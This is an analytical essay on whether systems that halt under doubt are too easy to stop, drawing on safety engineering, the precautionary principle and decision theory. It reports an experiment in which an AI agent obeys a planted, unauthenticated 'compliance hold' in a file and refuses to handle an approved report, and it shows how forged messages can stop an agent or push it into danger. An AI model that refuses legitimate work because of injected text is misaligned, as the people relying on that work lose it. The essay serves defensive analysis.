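# Whether Being Easy to Stop Is an Acceptable Price for Halting Under Doubt

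## What halting under doubt is and how it can be exploited

Halting under doubt is a design rule that makes a system stop, or do something more cautious, when it cannot tell whether it is safe to continue. Trains, lifts, chemical plants and payment systems follow some version of it. So do many AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. The rule protects people against dangers that the designers did not foresee in detail, but it also lets anyone who can create the doubt stop the system.

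*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office. An agent had to review a report on software-development metrics and was told to look for any sign of risk before acting and to stop if it found one. Xiao had added an "urgent compliance hold" to the report file, forbidding anyone to publish, send or act on the item. The notice stated that it came from an unauthenticated outside inbox and that nobody had checked it against any register of real holds. The file's official record listed the report as final and approved, with no restrictions. The agent pointed out this discrepancy but still treated the notice as authoritative and stopped.

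A decision not to act, or to ask first, is an abstention. Xiao calls it over-abstention when the task was legitimate and the agent should have gone ahead. Someone can cause this by planting a false notice that a report is on hold. They only need to be able to add text to a file the agent will read, even if they can't change the approval record or publish or delete anything. An agent that ignored all such notices would be harder to stop, but it would also send out a report that really was on hold. The question is whether the protection that stopping gives justifies being easy to stop, and how far the answer depends on what the system does once it has stopped.

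### Terms

A fail-safe system preserves safety when something in it fails. On a train, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if the pipe splits. Engineers extend the idea from faults to doubts. For example, a driver treats an unlit signal as an instruction to stop. The system's safe state is the condition it ends up in, which here is a stationary train.

What counts as safe varies from case to case. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, notes that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an international definition, adds that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process, and that a state that is safe with regard to one hazard may make another more likely. For example,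 a car that stops on a motorway cannot hit the car in front, but the lorry behind may well hit it.

A fallback action is what a system does when it is too unsure to carry on as normal, and halting is only one such action. A driver in thick fog can pull over, ask a passenger to look out, slow down, give the wheel to someone with better eyesight, or keep going and hope the road is clear.

When a system is in doubt because it cannot complete a check, it can either fail closed or fail open. A shop's card terminal that loses its connection to the bank fails closed if it declines the card, and fails open if it accepts the card and settles up later. Computer security has leaned towards failing closed since Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denial as the default in 1975, though Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, doubts that the advice carries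 over to machines that control physical things. Other systems have no safe way of stopping, so their designers aim to make them fail-operational, meaning that the essential function survives a fault, perhaps at a reduced level, as when a twin-engined airliner flies on after losing one engine.

A spurious trip is a safety shutdown with no hazard present, like a treadmill that stops because its safety cord has slipped off the runner's shirt. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a failure that causes one as a "safe failure". Calling it safe assumes that stopping does no harm. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists harms that spurious trips can cause, including lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart.

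### The fire door

Safety engineers worry mostly about accidents and security engineers about attackers, and these concerns can conflict. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fourteen formal methods for analysing both together, illustrates the conflict with a locked door, which keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire. If the lock is electric, somebody has to decide in advance whether it will release when the alarm sounds or the power fails, and on an escape route the natural choice is to release it.

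Instead of picking the lock, an intruder can set off the fire alarm and let the safety system open the door, as Kolb and colleagues point out. *Fail safe*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges that although a fail-safe shutdown prevents damage to specified things, the failure "still might cause a security compromise".

The conflict can be partly resolved. A push bar that opens the door only from the inside lets people out without letting a burglar in, although it doesn't help firefighters who need to enter. Changing the fallback can make a false alarm less useful to an attacker, even if the alarm is just as easy to trigger.

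### Two errors

A system that halts under doubt can go wrong by stopping without cause or by carrying on into harm. Both errors happen because harmless and dangerous situations can look alike. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the general structure of the problem, which is the same for X-rays, luggage scanners and aircraft inspections. The strength of the evidence for danger can be treated as a single number. Dangerous cases tend to have higher values than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. The decision-maker picks a threshold and responds to everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real dangers but also sets off more false alarms, because both kinds of case fall between the old threshold and the new one.

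They illustrate this with breast cancer screening. A stricter threshold finds 80 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women, while a more lenient one finds 95 cancers and raises false alarms for 50 healthy women. If a halting system had these rates, the lenient threshold would prevent 15 more disasters per 100 dangerous situations and cause 30 more needless halts per 100 harmless ones.

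Danger is usually rare, so the lenient setting adds many needless halts for each extra danger it catches. If one situation in a hundred is dangerous, then over 10,000 situations the lenient setting catches 95 dangers instead of 80, but needless halts rise from 1,980 to 4,950. Swets and colleagues make the same point about cracked aircraft wings in a companion article, *Better Decisions through Science* (2000). A missed crack can kill everyone on board, which is a reason to ground planes on slight evidence, but cracks are so rare that a lenient threshold would produce an unworkable number of false positives.

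The same trade-off appears in hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand describe it in their teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, considers a pipeline with two shutdown valves, one after the other, either of which can stop the flow. The second valve is there in case the first sticks, but either valve can also close by mistake, so needless stoppages happen twice as often as with one valve.

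Their general rule covers a group of n sensors that trips when at least k of them signal danger. The group still trips when it should with up to n − k sensors dead, and it tolerates up to k − 1 false signals without tripping. These two margins add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, increasing one reduces the other. With two sensors, the designer can guard against one missed danger or one false alarm, but not both. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, the group tolerates one failure of either kind.

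So both errors can be reduced at once, but only with more or better evidence. In Xiao's example, the agent already had that evidence in the approval record. It needed a way to weigh provenance, which is where a piece of information came from and who vouches for it.

Too many needless halts can also undermine the protection itself. Ye notes that frequent spurious trips erode operators' trust in a safeguard, and that operators may then bypass it, sometimes permanently.

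The threshold diagram does not account for attackers. The false-alarm rate measures how often harmless situations happen to look dangerous, but an attacker who fabricates evidence can choose how dangerous it looks and will aim above the threshold every time. Lowering the threshold makes this easier because weaker fabrications are enough. Raising it helps only if strong evidence is harder to fake than weak evidence, which is true of sensors that an attacker would have to tamper with one by one, but much less true of a written notice.

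### Safety and liveness

A needless halt takes away what computer scientists call liveness, the property that something good eventually happens. They distinguish it from safety, the property that nothing bad ever happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a blog post about a language for specifying software, illustrates both with traffic lights, which violate safety if they are green in both directions at once and violate liveness if one stays red forever.

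*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. It models a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set P of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement "Every approved report eventually goes out, and no unapproved report ever does" combines the two. An agent that stops at every notice ensures that no unapproved report goes out by giving up the guarantee that every approved one does.

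An induced halt is one that someone causes on purpose by creating doubt or raising a false alarm. It is an attack on liveness or, in security terms, on availability. No finite record of a halted system can prove that liveness has failed, because the system might still resume later. This helps an attacker, since a stalled report marked "pending review" looks like one that is receiving proper care.

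Deadlines change the classification. "The report goes out by Friday" is a safety property because it is violated at an exact moment, the end of Friday, and nothing done afterward can undo the violation. If a system halts on Thursday before sending the report and is still halted on Saturday, what began as a delay has become an irreversible failure.

Inaction is guaranteed to be safe only if the bad things in question are all things that the system itself would do. The software newsletter Computer Things remarks that a system which just sits there satisfies every safety property, because it never does anything bad. As a rule of thumb, this explains why halting is so attractive to designers, but it is too strong if taken literally. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include freedom from deadlock, where the bad thing is that everything has stopped. "The patient's oxygen never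 falls below this level" is also a safety property, and a ventilator that switches itself off will violate it.

### What the attacker wants from the halt

How much harm an induced halt does depends on who has to bear it and on what happens while the system stands still.

Some attackers only want to make the system stop. A passenger who pulls a train's emergency handle out of spite makes everyone late, but the train goes on once staff have checked the carriage. The false hold in Xiao's example is normally this kind of attack too. The loss depends on how long the stoppage lasts and how many people are waiting, so quickly checking the alarm and restarting prevents most of it.

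A forced default is an induced halt that gives the attacker something they wanted beyond mere delay. If the halt opens a fire door for a burglar, a fast restart is little help because the burglar is already inside. A false hold can also be a forced default if it keeps a damaging report out of sight until after a shareholder vote, because the people the report would have damaged get the result they wanted. In another week, the same notice would have delayed the company by only an afternoon. Whether an attack is a forced default therefore depends on the fallback action and the circumstances, and the attacker's technique may be the same either way.

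Some people also stop only their own request. A customer who enters the wrong PIN three times blocks their own card, and a user who words a harmless question alarmingly enough may get a refusal from a chatbot. Because nobody else loses anything, such cases should not count against halting under doubt, however easy they are to produce. This holds only if the halt stays within the one request. If wrong passwords lock an online account, for example, a stranger who knows only the account name can lock out its owner.

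### Why deliberate faults need their own analysis

Reliability engineers have good methods for estimating how often a system will stop needlessly. Lundteigen and Rausand treat these stops, called spurious trips, as random events with a constant average rate, so the expected number is that rate multiplied by the time. This is reasonable for accidental causes, such as a detector mistaking sunlight for flames. It is of very little use to a plant's managers for halts caused by an attacker, because the attacker picks the moment, and one stoppage on the worst day of the year may matter more than ten on ordinary days.

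Probabilities also combine differently for accidents and attacks. Kolb and colleagues compare fault trees, which trace how component failures lead to a system failure, with attack trees, which do the same for an attacker's steps. Suppose a door can end up open in two independent ways, with probabilities of 20% and 30%. Either or both may happen by accident, so the fault tree gives 20% + 30% − 6% = 44%. An attacker will take the better route, so the attack tree gives 30%. Closing off the 20% route cuts the probability of an accident to 30% but doesn't change the attacker's chance of success.

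Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that safety analysis usually calculates risk as likelihood times consequence and treats the two as independent. With attackers they are linked, because a larger reward attracts more effort. They add that redundancy protects less well against deliberate threats. Three sensors seldom fail together by chance, but a person who has learned to fool one may be able to fool all three. A record of few false alarms is also weak evidence that a system is hard to stop, because it may only mean that nobody has yet had much to gain by stopping it.

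## Arguments about whether doing nothing is safe

### The case for refusing by default

The best-known argument for stopping when in doubt comes from computer security and depends on which mistakes people notice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Under this rule, people can open a file only if they are on a list of permitted users. The alternative is to admit everyone except those on a list of banned users. Saltzer and Schroeder trace the rule to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

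A list of permitted users and a list of banned users will both contain mistakes. If an administrator leaves a payroll clerk off the permitted list, the clerk can't open the payroll file, complains, and probably gets access within hours. If the administrator forgets to ban a dismissed employee, that person can keep reading the file, and nobody has a reason to complain. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that refusing is the safer way to fail, because people soon notice a wrong refusal but may not notice a wrong permission. They add that the designers of a large system will always overlook some parts of it, and the default will apply to those parts.

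The argument holds only if someone knows about the refusal, can tell that it is wrong, and can get it reversed. After an induced halt, there may be no such person. In Xiao's simulated office, a planted notice stopped an agent from handling an approved report. Colleagues waiting for the report would notice the delay but might assume it was caused by a genuine compliance hold.

Another argument for halting is that it can usually be undone. An agent that holds back an email can still send it tomorrow, but it can't take back an email it has sent. Halting also gives people time to look at whatever the agent could not judge. This helps only if somebody is available to look, and when an agent halts on a Friday evening, nobody may do so until after the weekend.

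Stopping is also easy to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because flaws that let intruders in don't show up in normal use, so inspectors have to find them by going through the design line by line. A relay that cuts the power to a motor is very simple, and an engineer can confirm that it works far more easily than she can confirm that a driverless car will steer safely around any obstacle. But this only verifies that the motor stops when the relay opens. The sensors and software that trigger the relay determine whether it opens only when it should, and an attacker will try to fool them.

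Saltzer and Schroeder recognize that refusals can do harm. They list "unauthorized denial of use" as a type of security violation alongside stealing or altering information, and their examples range from crashing the system to firing a bullet into the computer. They also offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that departs from one of them needs a careful review, which may find that the departure does no harm.

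### When software controls physical things

Massacci argues that the 1975 advice rests on an assumption that Saltzer and Schroeder never stated. In his reconstruction of their reasoning, having no access is a safe state and a user who fails to get permission is back in that state, so a system that refuses has failed safely.

Massacci says the first step is true if the system's purpose is to let people use information. Saltzer and Schroeder define access as the ability to use stored information, and he finds that all but one of the examples in their general principles are about access to information. If Alice asks for an extra file and the system refuses, she still has all the files she had before, so her request has done no damage.

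Software now also controls cars, heaters and aircraft. When such a system refuses Alice's request, it denies her control as well as access, while the car keeps moving or the house keeps getting colder. Massacci therefore argues that "deny control" might not be a safe state. One of his examples is a heating system in Finland that left residents in the cold during a network attack.

Massacci's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after anti-stall software acted on faulty sensor readings and pushed the nose down. Citing the preliminary accident report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, he says the pilots tried to regain control at 05:43:11 and the software forced the aircraft into its final dive nine seconds later. He describes this as a computer denying an administrator's override. The comparison is loose, since the software kept responding to a stall that wasn't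 happening and had no step for considering and rejecting a request from the pilots.

The crashes are also relevant because a false sign of danger set off a protective action that destroyed the aircraft. Software that switched itself off when its sensors disagreed, leaving the pilots to fly, would have been safer, and that would also have been a halt. "Do nothing when in doubt" is therefore incomplete advice for an aircraft until the designers decide whether the software or the pilots should do nothing.

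Letting people override the machine also gives attackers a way in. Massacci imagines an experienced pilot on the ground who could take over any troubled aircraft by satellite, and points out that designers would also have to keep terrorists from using the link to crash it. He offers no rule for choosing between these dangers. He notes that the US Department of Homeland Security, in a catalogue of security measures, tells organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, such as fail-open or fail-closed, but doesn't tell them how.

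Massacci draws the line between information and control too sharply. A surgeon who can't open a patient's allergy record knows as much as she did before she tried, but the patient still needs an anaesthetic now. Refusing is safe when the situation can wait, whether the system handles files or aircraft.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar argument about the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". A mild version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, from the First European Seas at Risk Conference, comes close to a rule of halting under doubt. It says that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is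 sufficient to stop it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts mild versions of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one. As he defines it, the strong version requires strict controls on any possible danger to people or the environment that meets a minimal standard of scientific plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so it forbids every option, including inaction.

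Suppose a hospital's dispensing software receives a warning that a batch of insulin may be contaminated. A strong precautionary rule forbids giving a diabetic patient insulin from that batch, because contaminated insulin could kill her, but it also forbids withholding the insulin, because going without it could kill her too.

People nevertheless feel that the precautionary principle tells them what to do, which Sunstein says is because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on an equal gain. They assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They concentrate on one problem and overlook the side effects of solving it. An engineer who thinks of "off" as a machine's natural state could make all these mistakes.

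Sunstein prefers to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A machine could similarly check again, then ask someone, then slow down, and stop only if the evidence of danger is strong.

### Two attempts to make precaution workable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution by limiting when it applies. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses an example to show why nobody should follow this rule everywhere. One option yields 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first because 6 is better than 5. But if the good circumstances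 have a probability of 99%, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions: the decision-makers have little or no idea how likely the outcomes are, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and the outcomes under consideration are realistic. Buying insurance meets these conditions. The insulin case doesn't, because withholding insulin guarantees no acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's rule doesn't apply and there is no contradiction.

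Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. When caution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many decision rules recommend it, so the conditions don't settle which rule to follow when caution requires a large sacrifice or might not work.

Steel also argues that a fixed standard of evidence would not solve Sunstein's problem. If the danger of withholding insulin is as well supported as the danger of giving it, both dangers meet the standard, and the rule again forbids both giving and withholding it. His answer is proportionality, which has two parts according to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means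 preferring less costly precautions to more costly ones.

In the insulin case, consistency rules out "withhold any drug that could plausibly cause serious harm", because withholding insulin could also plausibly cause serious harm. The hospital has to find another precaution, such as taking insulin from a different batch. If phoning the manufacturer would protect the patient equally well and cost less, efficiency favours the phone call. Unlike Gardiner's conditions, consistency and efficiency provide some guidance in a hard case.

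### When somebody manufactures the doubt

Most of this debate is about doubt that exists because scientists don't yet know enough. Sunstein does mention that people invoke precaution for their own ends, such as European farmers who use it against American competitors more reliant on genetically modified crops, but he soon moves on to psychology. An attacker who sends the hospital a false warning about its insulin presents a different problem, because the attacker creates the doubt only to provoke the hospital's response.

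Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic screens out far-fetched fears, but it does little against a competent forger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by features such as coherence, precision and precedent. A forger can write a coherent and precise warning, and real medicine recalls provide the precedent. These tests assess a warning's content, so they can miss a forgery that checking its source would often reveal.

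The requirement that probabilities be unknown helps even less, because an attacker can create that condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for giving extra weight to the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The paper considers risk-avoidance the better basis for precaution. Risk-avoidance may also be harder to exploit, because an attacker would have to make disaster look more likely or more severe, while to stop a system that is averse to ambiguity they only have to make the probabilities unclear.

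Gardiner's condition about forgone gains holds up better. The hospital can work out what a missed dose would do to the patient without relying on the warning. If halting would do serious harm, worst-case reasoning doesn't apply, however alarming the warning is. But the condition offers no protection when halting is clearly the lesser evil, as with the fire door, because a burglary is much less serious than deaths in a fire.

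Steel's two requirements also limit what an attacker can achieve. If the hospital responds to a warning by fetching insulin from another batch, a forged warning wastes some staff time but doesn't deprive anyone of insulin. The forgery still fools the hospital but does much less damage.

Proportionality is weak because it depends on how large the risks appear to be. An attacker can write a more frightening warning, or forge a second one saying that the other batch is contaminated too. An attacker can also keep sending notices. Stopping for an hour to check one suspicious notice may be proportionate, but a new one every hour can keep the system stopped all week.

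Placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead makes matters worse when notices are easy to forge. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a way to shift that burden, so that firms must research the risks they create. This is reasonable for a chemical company, which knows its product and profits from selling it. But the recipient of a forged notice did nothing to create the doubt, and may have to spend hours disproving something the forger wrote in a minute.

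### Harm done and harm allowed

Many people believe that harming someone is worse than allowing an equal harm to happen to them, a view philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. If a system merely allows harm by stopping, this view supports stopping.

Treating harm we cause as worse than harm we allow could support stopping even when stopping is more dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying if the hospital gives her a suspect drug, and a 20% chance of dying from her illness if it doesn't. If all deaths count equally, the hospital should give her the drug. If a death the hospital causes counts three times as much as one it allows, giving the drug scores 0.3 and withholding it scores 0.2, so the hospital should withhold it. The patient would have good reason to object, because withholding the drug doubles her risk of dying.

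MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, try to show that the doctrine has absurd consequences when combined with the view that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. They begin with the remote effects of ordinary actions, such as driving to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers. A delay of milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child later does, including having children, is partly a result of the drive. Over the centuries, some people will die in road accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will escape accidents that would have killed them.

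The driver can't foresee any of this and has no more reason to expect harm than benefit. Even so, the possible harms and benefits don't cancel out on the views that MacAskill and Mogensen are criticising. Let p be the probability of some remote harm and q the probability of some remote benefit, and suppose that both are the same whether the driver goes out or sits still at home. A harm that she does has weight d, and a harm that she allows has a smaller weight a. A benefit has weight b either way. Going out then scores qb − pd and sitting still scores qb − pa, so sitting still scores higher by p(d − a). This advantage is small for one remote effect, but there are so many remote effects that the combined advantage outweighs any ordinary reason for going to the supermarket. These views therefore imply that the driver should do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

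MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as evidence that something is wrong with the premises. Their preferred way to avoid it is for people to act for the benefit of the far future. The benefits could outweigh the remote harms, but people would have to devote nearly everything they do to this goal.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses a less demanding reply suggested by David O'Brien. O'Brien's reply gives special weight only to harms that people intend or use as a means, in line with the Doctrine of Double Effect. The driver doesn't intend any of the remote accidents, so she can go shopping. The drawback, as the post points out, is that many who believe in a special duty not to harm want it to cover some side effects too. They think it wrong, for example, to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five, even though the death plays no part in the rescue.

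If O'Brien's reply is right, the hospital has no special reason to withhold the suspect drug. It doesn't intend to poison the patient, so it should weigh the risk of poisoning her equally against the risk from her illness.

Another reply, from the philosopher James Lenman, is that people may ignore consequences they can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what "can't foresee" means. It can't mean that the probability is below some fixed level, because a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake might be far too large when a million are. For the same reason, a machine shouldn't stop at the same level of doubt in every task.

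It's also unclear whether staying still always counts as allowing harm. In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate if you don't move. Lying there seems much more like killing than like letting die. The same goes for an industrial robot that freezes while pressing a worker against a wall. In another case, a man lies still in a sealed room while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off an explosion that kills someone else. He seems only to allow the death. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes the difference, but they still think that inactivity normally counts as allowing harm.

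Even if the machine only allows harm when it stops, the people who programmed it to stop have acted, and choosing its behavior in advance doesn't excuse them. Steel makes a similar point about governments. Some defenders of precaution appeal to the duty to avoid doing harm, but passing a regulation is itself an action, so this duty covers the harm that the regulation does. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a community considering whether to buy an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save a greater number of patients. They think buying it would be wrong because of the harm it would do, even if it made every resident safer overall.

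An attacker's involvement does not completely excuse the people who made the attack possible. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictatorship shares responsibility for the killings, even though the dictator orders them and could have bought the weapons elsewhere. Someone who installs a lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds has a much better justification than the arms dealer, but should still take the foreseeable burglaries into account.

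### When halting is a safe state

Calling a halt "inaction" settles very little, so a designer has to look at what happens to people and property after the system stops. A halt is a safe state if it meets five conditions:

1. It stays safe without power, control or anyone's attention.
2. Nobody depends on the system continuing to act.
3. People can undo it before the delay causes lasting harm.
4. It doesn't become more dangerous as time passes.
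5. It would still be harmless if many systems halted at once.

If all five hold, someone who forges an alarm can cause little more than a delay. If one of them fails, an attacker may be able to use the halt to do serious harm.

A car with its handbrake on meets the first condition, but a drone in the air doesn't, because it falls if its motors stop. It can hover instead, but only until its battery runs out.

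The second condition covers everyone who relies on the system, including people who never use it directly. A ventilator does not meet this condition, and neither does the electric lock on a fire door, because the building's owner relies on the lock even if she never uses the door.

A deadline can make the third condition fail, as when a false notice delays a report until after a shareholder vote. Restarting also must not depend on something the attacker has taken away. In Massacci's Finnish example, the heating controllers kept rebooting to restore an internet connection that the attack was still blocking.

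Nuclear reactors show why the fourth condition matters. Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of the full-power rate just after shutdown and around half a percent a day later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than six kilograms of water every second. The heat output keeps falling, but without cooling the danger grows, because the water level drops until the fuel is uncovered and begins to melt. The safe state is therefore shut down and cooled. An attacker who can only trigger the shutdown interrupts electricity production, but one who can also disable the cooling may cause a meltdown.

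The fifth condition is easy to miss when designers consider one machine at a time. Steel discusses a similar problem with antibiotics, which are a sensible precaution against infection when given to a patient before surgery but may encourage resistant bacteria when given to every patient. Likewise, one delivery robot stopping on a pavement is a nuisance, but a thousand stopping at once could block a city's pavements. An attacker can cause this with a single false message if all the robots act on messages from the same source. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that many users share and depend on. They were worried about information leaking between users, but their advice applies equally well to a shared stop signal.

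## Mathematical results on how much doubt stops a cautious agent

How much doubt an attacker has to create depends on the agent's decision rule. Economists have studied such rules for single decisions. Computer scientists have studied how often a learner must decline to answer over a long series of questions chosen by an adversary.

### The worst case over a range of probabilities

Suppose an agent gains 10 if it acts and the situation is safe, loses 100 if it acts and the situation is hazardous, and gets 0 if it halts. If the probability of a hazard is p, acting is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p on average. At p = 0.05, acting is worth 4.5, so the agent should act. The break-even point is p = 1/11, or about 0.091.

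Often the agent has no good reason to settle on one probability and may instead have an imprecise credence, a belief in the form of a range of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out the mathematical foundations of the maxmin rule for such cases. The agent calculates each action's average payoff under every probability in the range and picks the action whose lowest average is highest. This rule is less cautious than the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and would halt the agent whenever a hazard was possible.

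If an attacker plants a warning that the agent can't assess, the agent's belief widens from 0.05 to a range of 0.02 to 0.15. The worst case for acting is then 10 − 16.5 = −6.5, so the agent halts, even though the attacker hasn't had to make a hazard look likely. An agent that used the midpoint of the range, 0.085, would go ahead, because acting would still be worth 0.65. Under the maxmin rule, only the upper end of the range matters here, and the attacker only has to push it past 1/11. Reassuring evidence that lowers the bottom of the range from 0.02 to 0.001 doesn't change the decision.

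This weakness is hard to separate from the idea of halting under doubt. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) distinguish choices that you can convince others are right from choices that others can't convince you are wrong. With a range of 0.02 to 0.15, nobody can prove that acting is better than halting, or the reverse. Gilboa and colleagues add a principle called "Default to Certainty", under which an agent takes the option with a certain result unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every probability in the range. They proved that, under some standard conditions such as consistent rankings, an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences this way follows the maxmin rule. So if halting has a certain result, halting under doubt is equivalent to following the maxmin rule.

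They concede that the rule is extreme, and mention versions in which the agent uses only part of its range. For example, an agent might shrink its range by half towards the midpoint before looking for the worst case. If the original range starts at 0.02, the attacker then has to push its top past about 0.115 instead of 0.091. This gives the agent only a little protection and makes it slower to react to real dangers.

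Penalizing halting has a larger effect. If the penalty is 8, the agent compares −6.5 for acting with −8 for halting, and acts. To stop it, the attacker must push the top of the range above 18/110, or about 0.164. In general, if the penalty is c, the threshold is (10 + c)/110.

However, an agent that considers the loss from halting can be wrong about that loss too. Suppose genuine evidence puts the probability of a hazard between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst case for acting is −34, so the agent should halt and lose 8. An attacker then forges a message saying that halting might lose as much as 50. The worst case for halting is now −50, so the maxmin agent acts. This is a bad choice even if the hazard probability is only 0.2, because acting then loses 12 on average and halting would really lose only 8. The maxmin rule therefore lets an attacker use a false message either to stop the agent or to push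 it into danger. Designers can prevent this by estimating the loss from halting in advance and storing the estimate where outsiders can't change it, but it will sometimes be wrong because the loss varies with the circumstances.

### Keeping the status quo

*Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) proposes a different way to deal with options the agent can't rank. It assumes a status quo that people leave only for an alternative they prefer. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011), the test is whether the change increases the expected payoff under every probability distribution the decision-maker considers.

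With the same probability range of 0.02 to 0.15 and halting worth 0, acting is worth between 7.8 and −6.5. Neither option is better at every probability in the range, so the agent keeps to its status quo, whether that is standing still or carrying on. Its beliefs and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on which option is labelled the status quo.

Which option is labelled the status quo also affects how an attacker can manipulate the agent. If the status quo is standing still, an attacker can stop the agent just by confusing it enough to raise the top of its range above 1/11. If the status quo is carrying on, the attacker needs convincing evidence of danger, because the agent halts only when the bottom of the range is above 1/11, so that even the most optimistic estimate favours halting. But this second agent is easier to keep running when it ought to stop. If genuine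 evidence puts the hazard between 0.3 and 0.5, a forged all-clear that widens the range to between 0.05 and 0.5 will keep it going.

Bewley's rule prevents the trick of exaggerating the loss from halting to make an agent act. Under this rule, a halted agent acts only if acting is better under every combination of loss and hazard it considers possible. If it thinks the loss is between 8 and 50 and the hazard between 0.2 and 0.4, acting is not better under every combination, so the agent stays halted. But honest warnings about the loss won't make it act either, unless they are conclusive.

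In many tasks it's unclear what the status quo is. Xiao's agent had an approved report to review, and the status quo could be either an unpublished report or a report on its way to publication. The planted notice said that the item was on hold. An agent that accepts this as the status quo needs a conclusive reason to publish, so the attacker can stop publication without changing any estimate of risk.

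One reason to respect a status quo is that it may have a good record. Gilboa and Wang (2017) describe a person who treats "my current choice is the best" as one theory among several and keeps that choice as long as the theory explains past cases better than any rival. This reason doesn't apply to a hold that someone added to a file five minutes ago, because the hold has no such record.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI systems should allow for options that people can't rank. A person who has to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that learns from her choices will treat her as irrational. In their model, this gives the machine less reason to defer to her.

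For instructions to shut down, though, Benavoli and colleagues want no such gaps. They give the instruction absolute priority, so no benefit from the task, however large, can outweigh it. An attacker can't get round this by exaggerating what would be lost by halting, as they could with the maxmin agent. But anyone who can forge the instruction can stop the agent, however much would really be lost. Absolute priority therefore depends on a reliable check of who gave the instruction.

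### When more information widens the range

Learning something can widen a range of probabilities, which statisticians call dilation. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng credit Seidenfeld and Wasserman with the first in-depth study of dilation and give the example of a clinical trial with two patients, Oreta and Tang. A fair draw decides who gets treatment I and who gets treatment II. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is exactly 1/2, by symmetry. After the draw, we know which treatment she got but not which treatment is better, so whichever one she got, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

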